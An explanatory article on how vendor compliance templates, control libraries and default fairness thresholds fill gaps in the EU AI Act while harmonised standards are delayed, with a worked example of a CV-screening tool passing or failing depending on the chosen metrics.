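# Vendor compliance templates when AI law arrives before technical standards

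## What the AI Act requires and what standards were meant to supply

A compliance template is a ready-made form, questionnaire, set of controls or specification that a firm uses to meet a legal duty and record that it has done so. Software vendors, consultancies and AI developers write them. In the European Union, many now cover the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose.

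The Act states many of its duties in general terms. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications will have to make sure that the software reaches an "appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act gives no figure for this. Lawmakers expected technical standards to supply this detail before the duties took effect, but most of the standards are late. Firms have been using private templates in the meantime, and people disagree about whether these help firms comply or let vendors settle what the law means before any court or regulator has considered it.

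### How EU product law divides the work

The AI Act follows a pattern that EU law already uses for machinery, medical devices and many other products. Legislators write the *essential requirements*, which set out the general outcomes a product must achieve but not how to achieve them. Standards bodies write the technical detail. Before selling the product, the manufacturer carries out a *conformity assessment* to show that the product meets the requirements, sometimes with an outside body but often alone.

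The AI Act's essential requirements apply to *high-risk systems*. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams or remote biometric identification. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws, listed in Annex I, already regulate. Most duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The *deployer*, which uses the system in its work, has fewer duties.

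The European Commission treats Articles 9 to 15 as the essential requirements in its revised request for standards. Articles 9 to 14 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers and human oversight, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 separately requires the provider to run a quality management system.

Logging shows how a standard can give engineers something to build to and auditors something to check. Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. An engineer needs to know which events to record and in how much detail. *prEN 18229-1*, CEN's draft European standard on logging, addresses this in numbered clauses. The provider identifies the hazardous situations the system could create, uses their characteristics to choose a level of traceability,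 and then meets the requirements for that level. If the harm could be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. Separate clauses cover remote biometric identification and events that suggest a substantial modification of the system.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the long procedure that produces such a document. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards bodies, naming the legal provisions that need support. National delegations of experts then draft the text in a joint committee, JTC 21. They choose their verbs carefully because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. An annex maps the clauses of the standard to the articles of the law, and consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping.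 The draft goes to the national standards bodies for an enquiry (a round of comments) and then a formal vote. After publication, the Commission reviews the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the EU, a step called *citation*.

### What citation changes

A *harmonised standard* is one that a European standards body has written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. It has no legal force by itself. Adam Leon Smith calls this one of the most widely misunderstood points in the system in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*. Until the Commission cites it, a harmonised standard has the same status as any other European standard, however good it is. Smith, who runs a public tracker of the AI Act standards, points out that the standards bodies could in theory adopt one that was blank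 or wrong, so the Commission uses citation as a check.

A provider that follows a cited harmonised standard gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means it counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The European Commission, in its published answers on AI standards, says this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which would have to disprove conformity.

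If an authority doubts whether the recruitment software's logs are adequate, a provider that followed a cited standard can show that it did so, and the authority then has to establish that the system falls short anyway. Without a cited standard, the provider has to argue from the words of Article 12 that its own way of logging is good enough. Bisconti and Galisai see a benefit for assessors too. If every provider invents its own proof, assessors have to judge evidence in unfamiliar forms that are hard to compare.

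The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the cited standard addresses, so following a standard on logging creates no presumption about human oversight. The presumption can be rebutted, and the underlying duty still applies. Its strength also depends on the annex that maps the standard's clauses to the Act's articles. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption and leads to more litigation.

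Even a complete set of standards will not provide a numerical threshold for every requirement. The AI Act standards are mostly "horizontal", meaning they apply to AI in every sector, and Bisconti and Galisai argue that no horizontal standard can set performance thresholds that make sense everywhere. A rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool for medical diagnosis. They propose a second layer of sector-specific standards that would set the thresholds. Until those standards exist, a provider could fully comply with a horizontal standard and still have to decide for itself what level of accuracy is sufficient.

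### Where the standards stand

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. The Commission requested standards from them in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed it. A revised request in June 2025 moved the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

AI standards are hard to write partly because the same model can give different outputs for the same input and methods for evaluating models are immature. This makes it difficult to specify a test that independent laboratories can repeat with similar results. The committee's size and disagreements also contribute to the difficulty. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and heated disputes over working methods and participation rules.

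In October 2025 the standards bodies changed their procedure, aiming to finish by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result at enquiry. The standards bodies then leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version. CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary, but it means a first edition could be published with known objections unanswered. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more transparency in how the standards bodies do this work.

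One standard, EN 18286 on quality management for AI providers, has completed the process from drafting to citation by the Commission. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July 2026. The citation followed on 14 October 2026, a date that Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, also records.

The table below matches the ten areas in the Commission's request with the committee's projects. The project names come from *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July list by Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's standards portal. The two drafts with exact dates, the logging draft described above and CEN's *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity, have public catalogue entries.

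| Area requested | AI Act article | Standard | Latest recorded state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In development, July 2026 |
| Datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 (quality and governance), prEN 18283 (bias) | In development, July 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Went to enquiry 28 May 2026; publication due 30 May 2027 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
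| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281 (computer vision only) | In development, July 2026 |
| Robustness | 15 | No separate entry | Unclear |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Went to enquiry 7 May 2026; publication due 12 January 2027 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | In force as a cited standard since 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

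The Luxembourg list includes only the committee's major projects, so a draft on robustness or on accuracy in general may exist without appearing there. As of 21 October 2026, the European Parliament still counted one standard as finished and the rest as in development.

EN 18286 supports Article 17, not the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Providers therefore cannot yet claim a presumption of conformity with those requirements, which include data, human oversight and "appropriate" accuracy.

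The unfinished drafts also depend on each other. The logging draft has a "normative reference" to the risk management draft, which means nobody can fully apply the logging standard until the risk management standard exists.

The Commission took about eleven weeks to cite EN 18286 after its publication was announced. If the logging standard comes out on its listed date and the Commission moves at the same speed, citation would fall in mid-August 2027, three and a half months before the first high-risk duties apply. Skipping the formal vote might bring that forward. But the logging draft reached enquiry more than fifteen months late, and the cybersecurity draft more than eight months late. Smith also says that citation typically takes months or even years.

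### Which duties apply already

The missing standards matter differently for different duties, because some of the Act already applies and some of it does not.

The AI Act's bans came first, and eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, have been illegal since 2 February 2025. A ninth ban, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists all nine. Firms have no harmonised standard for working out whether a product is banned, but the Commission has published guidelines with legal explanations and examples.

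Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. Among other things, it requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, and to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking requirement.

Duties on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models. It refers developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. Firms must therefore already comply with the rules on bans,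 transparency and general-purpose models without a harmonised standard to follow.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them, partly because the standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

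For high-risk systems, the missing standards currently affect only how providers prepare. No provider can be in breach of Articles 9 to 15 today, because those articles do not yet apply. A firm that buys a template for them in December 2026 is preparing for duties at least a year away, and it may have to redo the work when the standards arrive. This is still a real problem, because choices about training data and logging are expensive to reverse, and a company designing a system now will want to sell it in 2028.

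Some systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. According to recital 39 of the amending regulation, a provider that has lawfully put even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, all the duties apply.

### Where private documents fit in

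Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, even after citation. A provider may instead interpret the Act itself and make its own case for conformity. *Standard Setting*, a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, lists books, websites, legal opinions and the work of industry alliances as sources a provider might use. Smith also includes a company's internal specifications. None of these gives a presumption of conformity, so the provider has to document how the specification connects to the essential requirements and carries a heavier burden of proof.

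International standards are in the same position. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, but the European Commission considers its goals and definitions out of line with the AI Act's requirements, so it asked for a new European standard for the quality management duty. A firm can still follow ISO/IEC 42001 and use parts of the result as evidence, but it cannot treat the certificate as proof of compliance with the Act.

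Annex IV of the Act lists what the technical documentation of a high-risk system must contain, and its point 7 covers standards. A provider that applied cited harmonised standards lists them, while one that applied none has to describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet the requirements and list any other standards and technical specifications it used. The second task takes much more work, because the provider has to write an explanation for each requirement instead of giving a reference number. A vendor's template is meant to supply the structure of that explanation and often much of its wording.

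Official forms might have filled some of this gap, but the EU has partly retreated from providing them. The original Act empowered the Commission to adopt a harmonised template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after sale. The Digital Omnibus removed that power, on the ground that providers should be free to tailor monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin.

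For most Annex III systems, nobody outside the company has to read the compliance documentation before the product goes on sale. Providers of hiring, education or credit-scoring systems assess their own conformity, whether or not they used a harmonised standard, so at that stage they are the main judges of whether a completed template is good enough. The first official to read the documentation may work at a market surveillance authority (the public body that checks products already on sale), possibly years later and after a complaint. A provider can also conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. It must document that conclusion and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

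Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. Under Article 43(1), providers of systems for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation or emotion recognition may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission may adopt when standards are missing). If they have applied no harmonised standard, or only part of one, and have no common specifications to use instead, they need an assessment by a *notified body*, an organisation that a state has authorised to assess products. Even a thorough private template does not remove this requirement. Unless standards for Articles 9 to 15 or common specifications arrive before 2 December 2027, every provider of a new biometric system in this group will need an outside assessment.

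Standards can also determine who assesses AI inside regulated products. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards, and recital 20 of the European Union's amending regulation confirms that this option remains available when the product contains a high-risk AI system. The manufacturer then needs standards for the AI requirements too.

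## How a template turns a legal duty into a form

A provider that assesses its own hiring software has to decide which evidence to collect and how good the results must be. If it uses a template, whoever wrote the template has already made many of those decisions. For example, where the AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, a template may have a box to tick if accuracy reaches 80%.

### The main kinds of template

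The products below show what firms can buy or download. They carry no authority on what the Act means.

The simplest kind of template is a questionnaire. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, breaks down the duty on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Four items are yes-or-no questions, such as whether documentation of the system's accuracy, error rates and limits exists. Six more need judgement, such as whether the accuracy thresholds suit the system's intended use.

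A control library is a larger collection of *controls*, each of which is one task or safeguard together with the evidence accepted as proof that it was done. The library maps each control to several laws and standards so that a firm does the work once. Modulos' *Answer every framework from the same controls* describes a commercial library with 26 frameworks and 929 controls, of which 453 serve two or more frameworks. It has 132 controls for the AI Act, 104 for ISO/IEC 42001, and 80 for the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary US guide to managing AI risks. *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)*, from a rival library called the Secure Controls Framework, lists article by article which of that library's controls match each passage of the Act.

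These mappings are useful partly because they show where the overlap ends. In an April 2026 comparison, the vendor Modulos counted 59 controls common to the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, and 63 required only by the AI Act. In *Why “Presumption of Conformity” Under the EU AI Act Changes the Compliance Game*, ISMS.online advertises a mapping from ISO/IEC 42001 to the Act, but warns customers that a certificate for an uncited standard is "a credibility lift, not a legal shield".

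Technical-documentation forms turn each item in Annex IV into a field, such as third-party tools, what the system optimises, and the trade-offs the provider accepted. Giskard, an AI testing company, sells HariLex, a platform that produces documentation and customised templates, alongside an "AI Act test". Public bodies offer free counterparts. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guide to technical documentation and another to accuracy, which covers statistical significance and benchmarks.

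Consultancies sell maturity frameworks, which rate an organisation's practices on a scale from basic to advanced, and phased programmes, which schedule the work week by week. A marketing page from EPC Group, a consultancy that works with Microsoft products, describes a phased programme with documentation in weeks 8 to 11 and the conformity assessment, a five-day workshop with the client's own staff, in weeks 10 to 13. Providers of hiring software are allowed to assess themselves, so a workshop like this could be the only assessment before sale. EPC Group also claims that a Microsoft template generates 70% of the technical file automatically from telemetry, the data that software records about its own operation. The consultancy supplies the other 30%, which includes the intended purpose, performance metrics, limitations and foreseeable misuse, and involves most of the hard judgements.

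AI vendors also give their customers compliance packs. Microsoft's *Establish AI Compliance Documentation* tells administrators to combine assessments against AI regulations in Compliance Manager, Microsoft's tool for tracking compliance tasks, with reports on deployed AI systems from Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building them. Microsoft says Compliance Manager has ready templates for the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894. The tool separates the customer's own controls from those the customer shares with Microsoft. A customer that builds on Azure can therefore get the AI, the form and some of the evidence from the same company.

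### What the law leaves open on accuracy

The accuracy duty shows how much a template's author has to add. Providers must declare a system's accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use, as the European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out. According to the Commission's *Recital 74* page, the right level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

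In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of predictions that are correct. In its request for standards, the Commission defines it more broadly, as the system's ability to perform the task its developers designed it for, and warns against confusing the two meanings. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) starts from the broader meaning and identifies four choices a developer must make before anyone can call a system accurate enough. Its running example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs.

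One choice a developer makes is which metric to use. The paper mentions a melanoma-detection app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always output "no melanoma" could be about as accurate across the general population while finding no cancers. A developer can instead measure *recall*, the share of melanomas that the system finds, or *precision*, the share of its alarms that are correct. These metrics weight missed cancers and false alarms differently. A developer can also multiply the penalty for one kind of error by a fixed factor, but then has to decide how many unnecessary examinations are as bad as one missed cancer. Some ethicists deny that anyone can compare such harms on a single scale.

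Developers who use several metrics must also decide how to balance them. The F-score merges precision and recall into one number, and a parameter sets how much each counts. The parameter's effect is not proportional, so an auditor who sees only the final score would struggle to tell which error the developer cared about more. Reporting the metrics separately avoids this, but each then needs its own threshold.

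The test data matter just as much, because a score predicts real performance only if the test cases resemble the people the deployer will use the system on. Developers often keep the same proportions of, say, men and women in the training and test data. Doing this for several characteristics at once requires a very large dataset, and a developer who balances sex and ethnicity separately can still have too few Black women to measure how well the system works for them. Photographs add another difficulty, since one patient may appear in several. Keeping all of a patient's images in the same set makes the score a better predictor of performance on new patients, but it also makes it harder to balance patient characteristics across the sets.

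The threshold comes last. A system that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should arguably do better than dermatologists, while one that only supports a family doctor could be useful with a lower score. A developer who compares the system with humans has to choose between the average human and the best one. If the system does something new, there may be no human performance to compare it with.

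Providers make these choices, but the law requires them to explain why. Annex IV requires the provider to justify its metrics, and the European Commission's text of the annex also requires accuracy figures for specific groups of people as well as overall. The annex does not specify what form the justification should take or how much accuracy may differ between groups. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming standard to leave most of this open too, describing how to select and validate metrics without setting acceptable levels. Their expectation is consistent with Bisconti and Galisai's view that no standard for all sectors can set sensible thresholds. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks, but it is uncertain whether anyone is developing them.

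### From the article to a score

The translation from Article 15 to a finished form starts with the legislators' decision to leave the number open.

The template's author then decides which tasks, called controls, count towards the outcome. In a sample assessment, Modulos divides Article 15 into 12 controls. Its library also has a control for monitoring "data drift", meaning changes over time in the data a system receives, and counts it towards both the AI Act and the NIST framework. Modulos chose to include this control. Monitoring drift is a sensible way to keep a system accurate after launch, but Article 15 does not mention it.

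Other engineering practices are more loosely connected to the legal duties they are meant to support. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* maps engineering practices to the Act and lists software containers as support for Article 15(1). A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, so it runs in the same environment everywhere. But the article requires consistent performance, and a hiring tool in a container can still perform worse when different people start applying.

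The template's author next turns the control into a question, and what a firm must know to answer it depends on the wording. A provider whose tests show 55% accuracy can truthfully tick Fraunhofer FOKUS's box for documented accuracy. It would have more trouble with the item on suitable thresholds, which is why the institute puts the two items in separate lists. A vendor that wants quick, comparable answers has a reason to prefer yes-or-no items.

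*MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) explains why a firm may not notice that it has translated a legal duty into a poor test. An engineer told to "assess robustness" looks for a benchmark and a number, while a lawyer reading Article 15 thinks about obligations and the state of the art. Neither can easily check whether the other's work is adequate. The provider's lawyers may therefore approve a test they cannot evaluate, chosen by engineers who did not know what the law required it to show.

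The vendor decides what counts as good evidence, and the customer chooses which files to submit. In an example from Modulos, the question is whether an invented insurance system's technical documentation is complete, current and under version control. An AI agent reads three files and reports "78% readiness" with two gaps. The model card (a short description of the model) has no change log, and the data sheet does not state how long the firm keeps its training data.

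Fixing both would improve the file but not the system's accuracy. That is not a flaw in this control, which concerns documentation, and Modulos also lets customers link controls to live measurements. But it is easy to mistake a high readiness score for documents for evidence that the system performs well. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer on job-matching software. It reports that technical testing in earlier audits revealed weak performance for some groups, which a review of documents alone could miss. It also says that completing such a catalogue does not establish conformity with the Act.

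On Modulos' platform, the customer's own staff set a control's status to "executed". If a linked measurement later crosses its threshold, the software changes the status back to "not executed" and notifies the person responsible. Scheduled assessments cover only controls not yet marked as executed. Between reviews, whether an executed control's status stays accurate therefore depends heavily on someone having linked a good test to it and set a sensible threshold.

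Microsoft's Compliance Manager assigns points to compliance actions. An action that prevents a problem earns 27 points if users cannot bypass it and 9 if it relies on them to follow a policy. Actions that detect or correct problems earn 3 or 1. Microsoft classes compliance audits as detective, so an audit earns at most 3 points, while encryption that nobody can bypass earns 27. This ranking makes some sense for information security, from which Microsoft takes most of its examples, but it has little to do with how many people a hiring tool wrongly rejects. Microsoft warns customers not to read its recommendations as a guarantee of compliance.

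### One hiring tool, two results

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A provider tests a CV-screening tool on 1,000 applicants from two equal-sized groups, each with 200 people qualified for the job.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Selected | 150 | 120 | 270 |
| Selected and qualified | 140 | 100 | 240 |
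| Rejected but qualified | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Rejected and unqualified | 290 | 280 | 570 |
| Correct decisions | 430 (86%) | 380 (76%) | 810 (81%) |

The tool selects 30% of group A and 24% of group B, so the ratio between the two selection rates is 24/30, or 0.80. The provider could now apply any of these tests:

| Test | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of at least 80% | 810/1,000 = 81% | Pass |
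| Selection ratio of at least 0.80 | 24%/30% = 0.80 | Pass |
| Accuracy of at least 80% in each group | 86% and 76% | Fail |
| Gap in wrongly rejected qualified people of at most 10 points | 50% − 30% = 20 points | Fail |

A provider can record a pass for the tool if its template contains only the first two tests. The tool fails under a template that caps the gap in wrongful rejections, because it rejects half of the qualified people in group B and 30% of those in group A.

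The selection ratio does not show this because it counts everyone the tool selects, qualified or not. Of the 120 people it selects from group B, 20 are unqualified, compared with 10 of the 150 from group A. Those extra unqualified candidates raise group B's selection rate but do not help the 100 qualified people the tool turns away.

Both passing thresholds are defaults in real products. IBM's *Accuracy evaluation metric* gives 80% as the default lower limit for accuracy in watsonx.governance, IBM's software for monitoring AI models. IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments* describes another IBM tool that by default flags a selection ratio below 0.80. If the invented tool had selected one fewer person from group B, its ratio would have been 0.793, low enough to be flagged.

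The choice of fairness metric matters more than the exact threshold here. DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness reference*, part of the manual for a machine-learning platform, offers eight metrics, all illustrated with hiring. Two need the tool's probability scores, which the example does not include. At DataRobot's default threshold of 0.8, the CV tool passes five of the other six. It fails only "true favorable rate parity", which compares how often qualified people in each group get selected (50%/70% = 0.71). A provider that wanted a pass could choose any of those five, and one that picked a metric without much thought would probably pass too.

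With 1,000 applicants in the test data, the 81% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, so the true figure could be below 80%. Somebody has to decide whether the estimate or the bottom of its range must clear the threshold. Somebody also had to decide which 400 people were "qualified". If the provider took those labels from past hiring decisions, the score measures how well the tool agrees with earlier recruiters, including any who were biased. Accuracy also depends on the mix of applicants. If only one in five were qualified, a tool that rejected everybody would be 80% accurate and pass the accuracy test.

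The stricter template also has a weakness. The provider could reduce the gap to 10 points by making the tool reject 20 more qualified people from group A. This would help nobody in group B and would lower overall accuracy to 79%.

The Act does not specify which template is right. If the provider uses ordinary accuracy as its metric, Annex IV requires it to document the 86% and the 76%, even if its template shows only the 81%. But those accuracy figures differ by 10 points, while the rates of wrongful rejection differ by 20. If the provider never calculates the wrongful rejection rates, a market surveillance authority reading the file may not learn that the tool turned away half the qualified people in group B.

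A template's author also decides what happens after a failure. For job-matching software, Forster and colleagues suggest separating hard constraints, which block a result until someone corrects it, from soft constraints, which staff log and use in later decisions. A 20-point gap could stop the tool or only appear in a report, depending on how the template's author classifies it.

### How one choice reaches many firms

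Default settings come into wide use without anyone having to argue for them. IBM's *Configuring fairness evaluations in Watson OpenScale* explains that this older product calculated only the selection ratio (which IBM calls "disparate impact") unless the customer selected more metrics. The newer watsonx.governance can also measure the difference in false negative rates, which would reveal the 20-point gap in the example. IBM's *Evaluation metrics* lists that measure among ten fairness metrics, and the customer has to know that it is the one they need.

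Defaults can also carry a rule from one country to another. DataRobot illustrates its 0.8 threshold with the US "four-fifths rule" for hiring, and tells readers that interviewing 80% of men and 40% of women "violates this law". Under the US guidelines that contain the rule, a ratio below four-fifths is evidence of discrimination but not automatically a violation. The AI Act has no such rule, so a European provider that keeps the default is applying an American rule of thumb, possibly without realising it.

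Dashboards then hide the choice from the people in charge. IBM markets its alerts as a way to "ensure compliance", and the software sends one when a metric crosses its threshold. If the provider of the CV tool monitored only accuracy and the selection ratio, it would get no alert and its dashboard would stay green. EPC Group describes reporting the trend in a client's Compliance Manager score for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, to the board every quarter. A director sees even less from such a chart, which shows whether the score is rising but not what the template leaves out. New customers already have a score when they first open Compliance Manager, because Microsoft calculates one from a default set of data protection controls.

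The choices made in a template spread as firms reuse them. Modulos says that a firm can explain an AI system's automated decisions once and count the work towards the AI Act, the NIST framework and rules in Colorado and California. This saves effort, but a weak control is then weak under all four. The consultancy EPC Group switches on Microsoft's template as part of its standard AI Act engagement, so its clients start from Microsoft's list of tasks. New templates are also getting easier to make. Microsoft announced in a customer notice a feature that turns the PDF of a regulation into a template, and said it would be available by default.

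Procurement can make a template hard for suppliers to avoid. Suppose a large employer sends every supplier of hiring software the same questionnaire, with boxes for overall accuracy and the selection ratio. A supplier has nowhere to report wrongful rejections, and must explain an empty box if it did not calculate the selection ratio. Suppliers then have a reason to measure whatever the form includes and reuse the answers for the next buyer. The Act requires providers to declare their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, which gives buyers some of the material for such a form.

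Some compliance software includes buyers' requirements alongside legislation. Modulos' library lists Microsoft's data protection requirements for its suppliers, with 22 requirements and 85 controls, and New York City's law on automated hiring tools, with 6 requirements and 9 controls. A firm that wants Microsoft as a customer may therefore treat a purchasing condition much as it treats a law.

It is less clear how often buyers ask for AI Act evidence. ISMS.online asserts that procurement teams "routinely ask" whether a supplier's certificate is listed in the Official Journal, but it gives no figures and sells software to firms worried about that question. The question is also confused, because the Official Journal lists standards, not certificates. Even so, a supplier that cannot answer may lose the contract, which is a more immediate threat than a regulator's visit after December 2027. Some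 legal scholars argue that practices that spread this way can eventually shape how courts and regulators read the law.

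## The case for privately written templates

The argument for letting private firms write templates is that no programmer can build to the phrase "appropriate level of accuracy", so somebody has to turn it into tasks before December 2027. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) quotes Michael Kolain, head of policy at the German civil society organisation Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie. Programmers know what to do with a standard, Kolain said, "but if you just tell them, 'Here is the law,' they don't". Kolain was defending official standards, but a vendor's template also turns the law into instructions that programmers can follow.

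Defenders of private templates argue that small firms cannot afford to translate the law into technical requirements on their own. They also argue that competing templates show what works before a standards body chooses one.

### Cheaper compliance and room to experiment

A template spreads the fixed cost of analysing the Act across many firms. If a vendor spends €500,000 on the analysis and sells the result to 500 firms, it needs to recover only €1,000 from each. Without the vendor, each firm would pay for much the same analysis itself.

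In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm predicts that the price will fall much further, with consultancies using AI to make compliance almost free for small businesses as well as large ones. Ohm says that most of what the AI Act requires is reading a long text, keeping track of information, summarising datasets and writing documentation, all of which language models can do. He counts only this kind of work as a compliance cost, excluding the cost of changing the product. A provider of hiring software might therefore pay almost nothing for its technical file but still face a large bill for fixing a tool that rejects half the qualified people in one group.

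Ohm also concedes that ambiguous rules are hard to automate. This is a serious limit here, because ambiguity is the reason firms want a template. A language model can, in seconds, write equally persuasive justifications for an 80% accuracy threshold and a 90% one. Better models won't solve this, because someone with the authority to set the threshold still has to choose it.

One argument for privately written templates is that nobody yet knows which tests predict harm, so vendors should be able to try different ones before a standard fixes one set. Suppose one vendor's template tests hiring tools for overall accuracy and another's tests for wrongful rejections. If tools that pass the first template attract many more complaints from qualified applicants than tools that pass the second, the standards committee learns which test to prefer.

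This works only if somebody sees the results. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, recommend that regulators systematically monitor how firms apply technical standards and use the evidence to improve guidance. The AI Act sets up no similar monitoring for private templates. Vendors don't have to publish their controls or report how their customers' systems performed, so a bad template could stay in use for years without the committee hearing about it.

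### What firms say they need

Kilian and colleagues based their study on in-depth interviews with 23 European organisations of between 5 and about 4,000 staff. The organisations included Mistral, which develops general-purpose models, and Helsing, a defence company. Defence is mostly outside the AI Act, but the researchers wanted to know whether the standards would affect defence firms indirectly.

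AI providers in the study expected to spend about €100,000 a year on dedicated compliance staff, plus 10–20% of management's time. One medical technology company put the cost of certification alone at more than €200,000, and legal technology companies reported annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000. These costs are a heavier burden for small firms. Spending €100,000 amounts to €5,000 per employee at a company of 20 people, but €25 at a company of 4,000.

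Firms were also unsure what evidence would count, especially for bias testing and robustness. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but did not know which performance validation methods an authority would accept. A template can supply a method, but it cannot guarantee that an authority will accept that method.

Defenders of private templates can also argue from the interviews that the official process has its own biases. Only a small fraction of the interviewed providers actively helped write standards, and some described the discussions as "one-sided". According to Kilian and colleagues, large US technology and consulting companies often make up most of the committees' participants. A small firm that distrusts a vendor's reading of the Act may have had no more say in the official reading than in the vendor's.

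The companies complained most about time, saying that a single standard takes at least 12 months to implement, even with outside help. OECD's *Making digital regulation work*, a post about the same study, gives 6 to 12 months. Both estimates were made when the high-risk duties were due in August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus has since given firms at least 16 more months.

The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study by Hacker and colleagues, which came out in November 2025, also before the postponement. It draws on 15 semi-structured interviews, most of them 38 to 55 minutes long, and a workshop with 15 participants. The researchers chose people with different positions, including some from civil society groups and some from companies that build or use AI. Two researchers then sorted the transcripts into themes without starting from a fixed theory.

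Several of the complaints describe work vendors already offer to do. The online bank N26 estimated that about 90% of the AI Act's conformity assessment overlaps with part of MaRisk, the German rules on risk management in banks. A small legal technology company wanted a matrix showing when compliance with a requirement of one EU law also satisfies another, and hoped it would not have to come from lawyers, who are expensive. Vendors such as Modulos sell control libraries that do roughly this. An engineering company said that everyone was "just muddling through on their own".

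However, these companies mostly wanted the European Commission and national authorities, not vendors, to supply ready-made templates, and the legal technology company hoped that legislators would support its matrix. Kilian and colleagues also call for official compliance templates and point out that Article 62 of the Act already requires the EU's AI Office to provide standardised ones. The interviews are good evidence that firms want help applying the law, but weaker evidence that vendors should provide it, since a vendor's template looks like the second choice of many of those asking.

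The two studies are also less independent than they seem. Robert Kilian, an author of both, runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI Association, an industry body. The association published the first study together with the General Catalyst Institute, where Linda Jäck works, and supported the second. CertifAI also belongs to a publicly funded consortium that is writing a voluntary quality standard for AI. The cost figures could still be right, but they are estimates by companies with a reason to complain about regulation, and they were gathered partly by people who sell help with complying. Neither study compared firms that used templates with firms that did not, so neither shows how much of the cost a template would save.

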